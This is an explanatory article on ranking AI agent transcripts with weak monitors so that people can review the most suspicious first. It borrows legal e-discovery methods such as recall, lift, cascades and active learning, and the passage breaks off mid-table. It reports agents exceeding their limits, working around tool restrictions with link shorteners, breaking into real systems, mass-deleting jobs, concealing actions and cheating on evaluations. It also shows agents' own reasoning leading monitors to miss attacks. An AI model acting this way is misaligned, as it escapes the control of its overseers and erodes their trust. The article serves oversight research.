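# Using weak monitors to prioritize human review of AI agent transcripts

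## The problem: more agent logs than people can read

In prioritized review of AI agent transcripts, software ranks the records of agents' work by how suspicious they look, and people read them from the top of the ranking down. An AI agent is a language model that takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and acts again until its task ends. Each run leaves a transcript, or log. Agents now produce far more logs than people can read, so someone has to decide how many to read. This decision is hardest when the ranking software is only moderately good. Lawyers who search company files for evidence face a similar problem, and they and researchers in information retrieval (the study of search) have developed methods for it since the 2000s.

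### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the log of one agent run. According to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary as it works, its tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a browser or a code interpreter) and the tools' outputs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists timestamps, error codes and, depending on the set-up, the model's written reasoning, file operations and network requests.

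*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. In one exercise, AISI gave agents based on nine models a set of 71 hacking puzzles and collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel.

A transcript can also differ from what happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A reviewer who doubts the transcript has to look outside it, which takes longer.

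### What counts as concerning

A concerning transcript is one that a careful, informed reviewer would say needs follow-up. Such transcripts can show many kinds of behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four by Claude: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. The nonprofit evaluator METR has so far listed 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each one on overreach (how far beyond its scope the agent knowingly went) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its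 actions), and 25 of the 44 had elements of both.

The final result of a run is a poor guide to how the agent behaved. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the right answer after bypassing a security policy or ignoring a requirement to ask the user for confirmation. To catch such problems, a person or an automated monitor has to review the steps the agent took.

The definition leaves developers some choice about which transcripts count as concerning. A developer that counts every link-shortener trick may have a great many to find, while one that counts only incidents like deleted databases will have very few.

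### What a monitor does, and what a weak one may decide

A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model or a small classifier, that gives each transcript a suspicion score. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how frontier AI companies use monitors. The monitors go through transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

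The score can be a number that the model writes at the end of its answer. In the monitor prompt from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, the score runs from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable, 0 means certainty that it did nothing suspicious, and 50 means no idea either way. The prompt also suggests treating the score as a probability. These two instructions would conflict on real logs. If one transcript in 10,000 is concerning, a monitor with no information about a particular transcript should give it a probability of 0.01%, not 50%. But a score that is inaccurate as a probability can still be useful for sorting, as long as concerning transcripts score higher than harmless ones more often than not. Halving or squaring every score, for example, doesn't change the reading order.

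A weak monitor ranks transcripts better than chance, but it is too unreliable to decide on its own whether any one of them is concerning. It can still set the order in which people read them, because a person makes every final judgment. If it ranks a harmless transcript high, a reviewer wastes a few minutes. If it ranks a concerning one low, the reviewer still finds it later, provided they read that far. Legal review also uses software this way. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who developed one of that field's standard methods, distinguish between using software to pick out documents for people to read and using it to label documents without any further human review (Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*). A weak monitor is suited only to the first use.

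Reviewers stop partway down the ranking, and every transcript below that point goes unread because the monitor gave it a low score. For those transcripts, the monitor's score in effect replaces human review. The safety of using a weak monitor therefore depends on where reviewers stop and on what anyone does to check the rest.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are concerning, and a weak monitor ranks them all. The monitor's top 10,000 include 80 of the concerning transcripts. Its top 50,000 include 95, and the other 950,000 include the remaining 5. A reviewer reads 10 transcripts an hour, and we assume for now that they recognize every concerning one they read.

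The table below shows how such a review stands at three possible stopping points.

| Measure | Meaning | After the top 10,000 | After the top 50,000 | After all 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all transcripts that are concerning | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Recall | Share of all concerning transcripts that the review has found | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of the transcripts read that are concerning | 0.8% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
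| Reading time | At 10 transcripts an hour | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 100,000 hours |

Reviewing every transcript would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. The monitor is very good for choosing which ones to read. The 10,000 transcripts it ranks as most suspicious contain 80 concerning cases, while 10,000 drawn at random would contain one on average. But it would be very unreliable for deciding which transcripts show misconduct. A developer that treated all of the top 10,000 as misconduct would be wrong 9,920 times, and clearing all the others would miss 20 real cases.

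As reviewers move down the ranking, each concerning transcript takes much longer to find. In the top 10,000 transcripts, they find one for every 12.5 hours of reading. The next 40,000 take 4,000 hours and yield 15 cases, at about 267 hours each. The last 950,000 take 95,000 hours and yield 5, at 19,000 hours each, which is more than nine years of one person's work per case. Whether the last five cases justify that time depends on what they are, which nobody knows before reading them.

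In a real review, the developer would not know that there are 100 cases. After 1,000 hours, it would know only that it had found 80 and that new ones were getting scarcer. It could use its own verdicts to compute precision, the share of the transcripts it read that were real cases. But recall, the share of all cases it had found, depends on the total number of cases, including those in transcripts nobody has read. Much of the mathematics of legal review is about estimating or bounding that total.

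The example underestimates the developer's workload in two ways. It assumes a million transcripts, but in September 2026 Anthropic reported a search through roughly 481 million. It also allows only six minutes for each log, which may be as long as a novel. Reviewers can save time by reading excerpts, and Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at only the start and end of some transcripts, or at a few turns around the moment of interest. However, reading only excerpts makes perfect recognition less plausible.

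### How legal discovery compares

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties obtain evidence from each other. In US federal courts, Rule 34 lets a party request documents and electronically stored information from another party (FindLaw, *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*). The party that receives the request must search its own files for whatever the other side is entitled to see. Grossman and Cormack write that even one person's email is typically too much to read in full.

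This problem led to technology-assisted review (TAR). In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) define TAR as using software to categorize each document as relevant or not, or to rank documents by how likely they are to be relevant, based on a person's judgments on a small part of the collection.

This closely resembles the problem with agent logs. In both settings, there is too much to read, the judgment that counts comes from people and takes a lot of work, and a machine can easily rank everything. Recall and precision also mean the same thing in both. Three differences limit how much carries over to agent logs.

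Relevant documents are common in legal review. Lawyers usually narrow a collection first, by person, date or search term, and Grossman and Cormack say that the non-relevant documents left often outnumber the relevant ones ten to one. About one document in 11 is then relevant, compared with one transcript in 10,000 that is concerning in the invented example. Someone reading at random would need to read 11 documents on average to find a relevant one, but 10,000 transcripts, which would take 1,000 hours, to find a concerning one. The comparison is a little unfair, because relevant documents are less common, and sometimes rare, before the collection is narrowed. Still, the gap is about 900-fold, so a method that works well for lawyers could fail on agent logs because it has too few examples to learn from.

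Agent logs also keep arriving during review, whereas the files in a lawsuit mostly stay the same while lawyers read them. A review of March's transcripts gives little assurance about April's, which may come from a new model that behaves differently. Delay is itself harmful, and GovAI recommends that companies report the time lag between an attack and its detection. In the invented example, a team of ten working full time would need about ten weeks to reach the transcript ranked 40,000th. If that transcript contained misconduct, the agent could have repeated it many times by then.

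Finally, an AI agent writes the log, often including its own account of why its actions are fine, and the monitor reads that account. People whose emails end up in a lawsuit rarely wrote them with ranking software in mind, and most were not explaining their conduct to anyone. An agent's account can mislead the monitor. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, and tried new monitors on the three it had studied in depth. The monitors would have missed one of the three, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

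That can happen even when an agent isn't trying to fool its monitor, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in these incidents. METR likewise reports that none of its 44 incidents involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is only partly reassuring, because METR can only list incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. The monitor's errors may not be random, and the transcripts in which an agent argued most persuasively for a bad action could all rank near the bottom.

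### Three aims for a review

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the burden of proof for a log analysis depends on its goal. Three goals come up when people review agent logs, and they require quite different amounts of reading.

A developer needs to **find nearly every case** when each one calls for its own repair. For example, Anthropic notified each government agency whose websites were involved in its models' unintended actions, and it could not have notified an agency whose case it had missed. Recall is the right measure for this goal, and the developer faces the full increase in reading from the invented example, where going from 80% to 95% recall means reading five times as much.

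**Finding at least one case of each kind** is enough for a developer that wants to fix causes. It would probably learn little more from fifty transcripts of the same link-shortener trick than from the first three. Similarly, Grossman and Cormack say a legal review may end when very few of the top-scoring remaining documents are relevant, and those few are neither novel nor important.

One kind of misconduct might account for only two of the 100 concerning transcripts. If the monitor's misses were spread evenly across kinds of misconduct, the chance that both lay outside the top 10,000 would be 20/100 × 19/99, or about 4%, so reviewers would very likely find at least one in 1,000 hours of reading. But if the monitor can't detect that kind, both may be among the five lowest-ranked of the 100, and reviewers could reach 95% recall without seeing either.

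When the question is whether anything severe happened, confirming that it did takes much less reading than ruling it out. One confirmed deletion of a production database is enough to answer yes, and a reviewer might find one in the first hour. False alarms do little harm because such events are rare and a person can easily check the flagged cases. Kirgis and colleagues use the same example and conclude that the evaluator should concentrate on not missing cases.

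A "no" answer is a claim about all million transcripts, most of which nobody has read. Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but that finding could be only as reliable as the automated scans behind it. Recall does not help much with this aim, since it counts every case equally. In the invented example, recall after 5,000 hours would be 95% whether the five remaining cases were all trivial or included the worst of the hundred.

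## How a monitor puts transcripts in order

A reading queue needs one score per transcript, but a monitor often produces many scores for one transcript, or the same score for thousands of them. The method a developer uses to turn these scores into a ranking can move a concerning transcript by tens of thousands of places.

### What the monitor reads at one time

A monitor can score a single action, an episode of several consecutive actions, or the whole run. The right unit depends on the behavior. Dubois and colleagues point out that a tool timeout is visible in a single tool call, while an inconsistency may only show up across a whole conversation. A monitor also needs context to recognize many kinds of misconduct. For example, a command that deletes a database looks the same whether or not the user asked for it.

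Giving the monitor the whole run supplies the context, but language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long inputs. Anthropic measured this in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. On 20 hard test transcripts, run three times each, its monitor caught 87%. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless log were added before each transcript, and 32% when another 200,000 were also added after it. But on the company's internal test set, the monitor caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens added before, so the loss depends a lot on the cases. In normal use, Anthropic runs the monitor many times within one transcript.

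A developer can also score both whole runs and the individual actions within them. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a monitor that labels both. The action labels also show a reviewer where to start reading in a novel-length log.

### From many action scores to one

If the monitor scores actions, the developer has to combine them into a score for the run. Three simple ways are to take the maximum, take the mean, or count the actions above some threshold. They can disagree completely, as three invented runs show:

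| Run | Maximum | Mean | Actions above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200 actions, one scored 95 and the rest 5 | 95 | 5.45 | 1 |
| B: 200 actions, all scored 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C: 20 actions, five scored 60 and the rest 10 | 60 | 22.5 | 5 |

Ranking runs by their maximum step score puts run A first, ranking by the mean puts B first, and ranking by the number of flagged steps puts C first. If A contains one unauthorized deletion and 199 routine steps, the routine steps pull its mean down and it ranks low. The maximum suits harm that takes a single step, while the count moves a run up the list when the agent keeps trying.

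Ranking runs by their maximum score tends to push long runs to the top of the queue, because they have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose the monitor wrongly gives a high score to 1% of harmless actions, independently of each other. A harmless run of 10 actions then has about a 10% chance of at least one high score, and a harmless run of 200 actions has an 87% chance. In practice, false alarms probably come in clumps, because the same odd-looking set-up triggers the monitor repeatedly, so the effect should be smaller. A developer can reduce it further by ranking each run only against others of similar length.

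### Breaking ties

Language models tend to give round numbers as scores. Dubois and colleagues warn that scores sometimes cluster at particular values, such as the ends of the scale. Some scanners (automated tools that look for a pattern in logs) use only a few values. The scanner in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning, reports its confidence only as high, medium or low. Sorting a million transcripts by that rating would only divide them into three very large groups.

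Ties matter when the reading budget runs out partway through a group of transcripts with the same score. In the invented example from the previous section, 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are concerning. Suppose 8,000 transcripts score above 80 and contain 77 of the concerning ones, and another 10,000 all score exactly 80 and contain 15. A team that can read 10,000 transcripts will read the first 8,000 and 2,000 of the tied ones. If it picks those 2,000 at random, it can expect to find 3 more cases, for a recall of 80%. Depending on which tied transcripts it reads, though, recall could be anywhere from 77% to 92%.

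Averaging the scores of several monitors gives a finer ranking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it searched its tests of AI agents for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models each rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool averaged the ratings. One model can give 10 different whole-number scores, but the average of three can take 28 values. Developers should break any remaining ties at random, because sorting tied transcripts by date or file name could put every run of one agent at the back.

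### Why order matters and calibration does not

Since only the order matters, a monitor's scores don't need to be calibrated, meaning accurate as probabilities. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful order. In the invented example, a monitor that gave every transcript a probability of 0.01% would be exactly right on average but wouldn't rank any transcript above another.

Scores need to be comparable across everything in the queue. Suppose a monitor gives harmless hacking exercises a 60 and harmless office work a 5. A concerning office run that scores 40 stands out from other office work, but reviewers reach it only after every harmless hacking exercise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with scanners built to find flaws in tests of AI agents, including cases where an agent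 could get the answer without doing the task. The scanners wrongly flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench, a test in which agents are supposed to break into software. Separate queues for different types of work would avoid the problem, but someone would then have to decide how much to read from each.

### Gain curves, lift and work saved

A gain curve plots recall against the number of transcripts read. Reading in random order gives a straight line on average, so reading half the transcripts finds about half the cases. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

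**Lift** is precision divided by prevalence. It equals the number of cases in a set of transcripts divided by the number expected in a random set of the same size. In the invented example, the top 10,000 transcripts have a precision of 0.8% and the prevalence is 0.01%, so the lift is 80. The next 40,000 contain 15 cases, which gives a precision of 0.0375% and a lift of 3.75.

**Work saved over random reading** is the share of the collection a reviewer avoids reading by following the queue instead of reading at random to the same recall. A random reader must read a share R of the collection to expect a recall of R. If the queue reaches that recall after k of N transcripts, the work saved is R − k/N. For example, if the queue reaches 80% recall after 10,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts, the work saved is 80% − 1% = 79%, or 790,000 transcripts.

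| Part of the queue | Cases | Precision in this part | Lift in this part | Recall by the end | Work saved by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 80 | 80% | 79% |
| Next 40,000 | 15 | 0.0375% | 3.75 | 95% | 90% |
| Last 950,000 | 5 | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Work saved rises from 79% to 90% over the middle part of the queue, even though finding each case there takes about 267 hours of reading. It rises because finding a case by reading at random would take 1,000 hours. Work saved is useful for comparing two monitors at the same recall, but it's a poor guide to when to stop reading, since nobody plans to read at random.

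Developers often describe a monitor by a single number instead, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen concerning transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the cases are spread evenly within each part of the queue, the monitor in the example has an AUC of about 0.965. A second monitor that spread all 100 cases evenly through its top 70,000 transcripts would have about the same AUC, but its top 10,000 would contain only 14 cases instead of 80. It would reach 100% recall after 70,000 transcripts, though, while the original monitor may need nearly the whole million. The original is therefore better for a team with 1,000 hours, and the second is better for a team that must find every case. Because the AUC doesn't reflect this difference, a developer should look at the gain curve around the number of transcripts it has time to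 read.

### Cascades

Running a strong model over every transcript is expensive, so developers often use a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks every transcript and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger monitor. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts worked this way. The final recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the stronger monitor's recall on the cases it receives. If the filter passes on 90 of 100 cases and the stronger monitor keeps 80% of those, 72 can reach a person. Improving the stronger monitor can't recover the 10 cases that the filter dropped.

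The stronger monitor's recall has to be measured on the cases that get through the filter. Suppose each monitor alone would catch 80 of the 100 cases. The cascade catches 80 if both miss the same 20, but only 60 if their misses don't overlap. Multiplying the two rates gives 64, which is right only if their errors are independent.

Cascades are attractive because they save reviewers a lot of reading. In Anthropic's April 2026 pipeline, the second stage discarded 95% of what the first stage had flagged. When the company planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four of them. At those rates, a second stage that received the top 50,000 transcripts in the invented example would keep 2,500, including 76 of the 95 cases. People could read those 2,500 in 250 hours, while reading straight down the queue would take 1,000 hours to find 80 cases.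 But five transcripts give only a very rough estimate of the share of cases the second stage keeps, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%.

The pipeline also lost real cases. Mythos Preview had twice inadvertently mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, and the first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage dropped them. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasized high-risk behavior, although it would have liked to see these incidents too. The two stages used different criteria for concerning behavior, and a case had to meet both.

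A filter should therefore err toward flagging too much. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, for example by asking them to flag any internet search, because people can cut down false positives later. Developers can also have the stronger monitor reorder the queue without discarding anything. A case it misjudges then moves down the queue, but reviewers can still reach it if they read far enough.

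### Scanning in practice, and checks against people

UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can scan thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps: define the purpose, organize the transcripts, read some of them, refine the question, design a scanner, validate it against human judgment, and use the results.

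Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the steps on agents that refused to do hacking exercises. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed many phrased differently. They replaced it with a language model that sorted runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples, the model scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and a single researcher supplied the labels.

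Mohl and colleagues got much more mixed results on harder questions. They compared scanners based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human verdicts on four kinds of flaw in agent tests. The scanners' sensitivity, or recall (the share of human-confirmed flaws they flagged), ranged from 17% to 93%. GPT-5.4 did best at spotting tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. Sonnet 4.6 did worst at spotting broken tools and could barely distinguish good runs from bad ones, probably because failed commands are common and the scanner couldn't identify which ones the test's designers had intended.

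Coarse scores also limit how well a monitor can order a queue. Their best scanner caught 93% of the guessable tasks but also flagged 14% of the runs without the flaw. If those rates held for a million transcripts, 100 of which had the flaw, reviewers would have about 140,000 flagged runs to read, with a lift of less than 7. The scanner could do little to rank those runs because it scored them only from 0 to 3.

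Measuring recall is difficult when cases are rare. Mohl and colleagues estimated that a usable figure needs about 100 confirmed cases, which means labeling around 1,000 transcripts if 10% have the flaw. In the invented example, it would mean labeling all million. To save effort, they had people label a higher proportion of the flagged runs than of the unflagged ones in each test, then weighted the results. If people read 25 out of 500 unflagged runs, each flaw they find there counts as 20. They still fell short of 100 confirmed cases, and some of their estimates are very imprecise. For example, they estimated GPT-5.4's sensitivity to broken tools at 74%, with a confidence interval from 42% to 100%. The human labelers could also see the scanners' output, which may have biased their verdicts toward it.

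People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed others. Checking only flagged cases helps measure precision, but not recall. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) therefore gives its rates as lower bounds, ranging from 0.1% of logs for one type of cheating on a coding test to 4.8% on a hacking test. UK AISI did estimate how often its cheating monitor missed cases, using examples that people had found by hand. This is better, but it can't measure misses of a kind that people also overlook.

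Agreement between monitors is no substitute for human labels, because two models may well miss the same problems. *Transect* (2026), which describes a reporting tool built on Inspect Scout, notes that scanners can agree with each other without being valid.

### Where the order breaks down

Suppose that 80 of the 100 concerning transcripts are of kinds the monitor detects well, and 76 of them rank in the top 10,000. The other 20 are of a kind it tends to score too low, and only 4 of them rank that high. Overall recall is still 80%, but it is 95% for the first group and 20% for the second. A reviewer who finds fewer and fewer new cases may conclude that few are left, even though most of the second group is still unread.

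Anthropic's September 2026 test of its offline monitor shows how large such differences can be. The company ran the monitor, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and followed by a second-stage filter, on three of the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions during the attack in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, but only about 1% in the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which it would probably have missed. The monitor in the April pipeline, which used an earlier model, flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If the newer monitor has a similar false alarm rate, a queue based on the mean score or the share of flagged actions would have placed the Mythos 5 attack among routine work.

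Removing the model's stated reasoning from the Mythos 5 transcript raised the share of actions the monitor flagged from about 1% to about 50%. Anthropic left in only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, though. In the third incident, which involved an internal research model, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and described it in its reasoning. The monitor found nothing to flag in the messages, tool calls and results, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious. But a monitor can't rely on such admissions, since UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

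Scoring each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and ranking it by the higher score, would probably have brought all three incidents to a reviewer's attention, but this method also produces more false alarms. When Mohl and colleagues flagged a run if either of their two scanners did, they caught 75% of the cases where agents had access to the answer, compared with 70% and 42% for the scanners separately. They also wrongly flagged 20% of the other runs, up from 16% and 5%. Three incidents are too few to show how often either version of the monitor would fail, or whether both would miss some other kind of misconduct.

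## Using reviewers' verdicts to reorder the rest

A monitor ranks transcripts before anyone has read them. As people work down the queue, their verdicts provide better information than the monitor's ranking. If the transcript in 300th place turns out to be concerning, a similar one may be in 300,000th place, where a fixed queue would leave it. Active learning, in which software learns from each batch of verdicts to choose the next batch, can move it up.

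### How the loop works

*Continuous Active Learning for TAR* (Grossman and Cormack, 2016) demonstrates the loop on 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as Florida governor. The task is to find every email about the company Apple. A search for "apple" brings up an email about Apple executives' addresses, which the reviewer marks as relevant, and one from a person named Jo A. Apple, which the reviewer marks as not relevant. A classifier, a small program that learns which words separate the two groups, might then treat "Steve Jobs" as a sign of relevance and "Mrs. Apple" as a sign against it. It rescores the unread emails, the reviewer judges those that now score highest, and the classifier retrains on all the verdicts so far.

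Later verdicts can correct the classifier's mistakes. In the example, the classifier learns to treat "TechNet" as a sign of relevance and suggests an email about TechNet and broadband. After the reviewer rejects that email, the classifier gives the word less weight.

Reading the highest-scoring documents and retraining until the review ends is called continuous active learning. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out a version named AutoTAR that has no settings to tune:

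1. Find one relevant document, or write one from the description of what you are looking for. Put it in the training set.
2. Set the batch size, B, to 1.
3. Draw 100 random documents and temporarily label them "not relevant".
4. Train the classifier on the training set plus these 100 documents, then remove the 100.
5. Have a person read and label the B unread documents that score highest.
6. Add those documents to the training set.
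7. Increase B by a tenth, rounded up.
8. Repeat from step 3 until reviewers have found enough.

Step 3 gives the classifier negative examples that nobody has to read. Some of the 100 may be relevant, but this matters little when relevant documents are rare. In the invented example from the earlier sections, where 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are concerning, a random 100 would include a concerning one only about 1% of the time, and the next round would replace it. Using 1,000 random documents instead of 100 seemed to worsen the results.

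The batches grow slowly at first, from 1 transcript to 11 in steps of one, then to 13, 15 and 17, so early verdicts affect the ranking almost at once. Later batches are larger to save computing time. This schedule covers 10,000 transcripts in 54 batches, while retraining after every transcript would mean rescoring the collection 10,000 times. Faster computers have made frequent rescoring less of a problem. The *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a tool for researchers screening studies, retrains after every decision inside a web browser. But a team of ten people reading agent logs would still need at least ten transcripts at a time to keep everyone busy.

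### Three ways to pick the next batch

The loop could also select the documents the classifier is least sure about (uncertainty sampling) or select at random. Reading the highest-scoring documents finds cases soonest. Uncertainty sampling aims to improve the classifier, even if the reviewer finds fewer cases in the process. Random selection isn't affected by the classifier's mistakes, but when cases are rare, nearly everything the reviewer reads is harmless.

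*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared highest-score, uncertainty and random selection on eight legal matters with about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents each. Cormack and Grossman simulated the reviewer by replaying verdicts from earlier reviews. Each batch had 1,000 documents. The first batch came from a keyword search for the highest-score and uncertainty methods, while the random method used random documents throughout. For uncertainty and random selection, training stopped at some point and the reviewer then read down the final ranking. The comparison favored these two methods by using whichever stopping point turned out to require the least reading.

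The table shows how many thousands of documents the reviewer had to read, including training documents, to reach 75% recall.

| Matter | Prevalence | Highest score | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
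| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training did worst in every matter, by the widest margin in the three with the lowest prevalence. Uncertainty sampling came close to the highest-score method, but only because the point at which to stop training was chosen in hindsight. In matter 201, stopping training after 2,000 documents would have meant reading 237,000 documents instead of 7,000. The highest-score method avoids this risk because its training never stops.

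Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the result, since they have trademarked the term "continuous active learning" and filed patents on the method. But the simulation was fairly demanding in one respect, because the reviewers' verdicts it replayed included mistakes. In matter A, only 31% of the documents the reviewers marked relevant were relevant.

With the highest-score method, reviewers read about 1.5 to 4.6 documents for each relevant one they found. In the invented example, reviewers reading down the monitor's fixed ranking must read 125 transcripts per case to reach 80% recall. A loop that closed even part of that gap would save a lot of work. However, the lowest prevalence in these tests was 0.25%, 25 times the prevalence in the example, and every matter had more than 1,000 relevant documents for the classifier to learn from.

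### One phase or two

In a one-phase review, a document counts as found only if a person has read it, and all the reviewers' verdicts train the classifier. In a two-phase review, people first train the classifier, then apply a cutoff to its final ranking. Another team may then read the documents above the cutoff, or the lawyers may hand them over without checking each one for relevance.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, argue that the choice should depend on what each verdict costs. Suppose a training verdict costs α and a second-phase verdict costs β. If reviewers train on t batches of b documents, and then have to read ρ more to reach the recall target, the total cost is:

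αbt + βρ

Another training batch reduces the total cost only if it removes more than bα/β documents from the second phase. If all verdicts cost the same, a batch of 200 has to remove more than 200. Reading the 200 highest-scoring documents already removes those 200, so any improvement in the ranking is a gain. If training verdicts cost ten times as much, the batch has to remove more than 2,000, which becomes unlikely as the classifier's improvement slows.

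This reasoning was supported by simulated reviews of news articles and emails with a recall target of 80%. When all verdicts cost the same, a two-phase review with uncertainty sampling cost about 10% to 21% more than a one-phase review that selected the highest-scoring documents. When training verdicts cost ten times as much, a two-phase review that also trained on the highest-scoring documents cost 36% to 47% less than the one-phase review.

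Some law firms think training the classifier requires expensive reviewers, because a mistaken training verdict can affect many other documents. Yang and colleagues mention associates billing up to $1,000 an hour for this work, compared with perhaps $40 for contract lawyers. The 2014 comparison suggests that a single, fallible reviewer is good enough. Grossman and Cormack also recommend feeding second-phase verdicts back into the classifier, which turns a two-phase review into a continuous one.

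Freezing the classifier early looks like a bad idea for agent logs. If the 80 cases in the monitor's top 10,000 are spread evenly, reviewers will have found only about 8 after reading 1,000 transcripts, which is very little to train on. Accepting everything above a cutoff without reading it is worse, since 99.2% of the top 10,000 are harmless. A developer with expensive experts could instead have cheaper reviewers read every transcript in the queue and send the apparent cases to an expert. The expert would correct false positives before they affected the classifier, but would not see cases that the first reviewer had dismissed.

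### Starting when almost nothing is concerning

A classifier can't learn what misconduct looks like without an example, a problem called the cold start. In matter 203 of the 2014 comparison, the researchers also tried starting from 1,000 random documents, only two of which were relevant. The loop then needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, instead of 6,000. Random starts would be even less useful for agent logs, because in the invented example 1,000 random transcripts have about a 90% chance of containing no cases.

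One solution is to start with the monitor's ranking. *LAUD* (2025), a method for training text classifiers, similarly uses an off-the-shelf language model to start active learning. In the invented example, one in 125 of the monitor's top 10,000 transcripts is concerning. If these cases are spread evenly, there is a 45% chance that the first 100 transcripts contain none, falling to 2% for the first 500. A reviewer can therefore expect to read for a day or two before finding the first case.

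Negative verdicts from those first days are still useful. If the monitor keeps flagging harmless hacking exercises, the classifier can learn to rank them lower. But it may also rank real cases that resemble them lower, so it makes sense to keep following the monitor's order until reviewers have found at least a few real cases.

The developer can also write the first example. In AutoTAR's tests, this could be as simple as a request for documents on "fantasy football, gambling on football, and related activities". Cormack and Grossman found little difference between starting with a written example, a document found by keyword search, and a randomly chosen relevant document. A developer could write a short log in which an agent deletes a database without permission, or use a log from a past incident. A constructed log may be shorter and tidier than real ones, so the developer should remove it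 from the training set once there are enough real cases.

Even a good example does not help much if there is little else to find. AutoTAR's failures generally came on topics where it struggled to find many relevant documents beyond the first. *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) reports similar trouble with uncertainty sampling on 43 categories of news. The classifier started with five relevant and five irrelevant articles. In four of the categories, it had found at most two more relevant articles after 200 rounds, and it recognized none in a separate test set.

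Cormack and Grossman say that such failures are easy to notice, because the loop finds almost nothing, and that the user can start again with another example. That is reasonable for a lawyer who knows that relevant documents exist. But a developer reviewing agent logs may not know whether they contain any misconduct, so a failed search could look the same as a search of logs that contain none.

### Combining the monitor's score with the text

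The classifier can use the monitor's score as one feature alongside others, such as the words in the log, the tools the agent used and the type of task. A logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products, and converts the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z).

Suppose reviewers have found several cases involving link-shortening services and have dismissed many hacking exercises that the monitor had scored highly. The classifier might then learn this formula, whose numbers are invented:

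z = −9 + 0.06 × monitor score + 3 (if the agent used a link shortener) − 2.5 (if the task was a hacking exercise)

| Transcript | Monitor score | z | Estimated probability |
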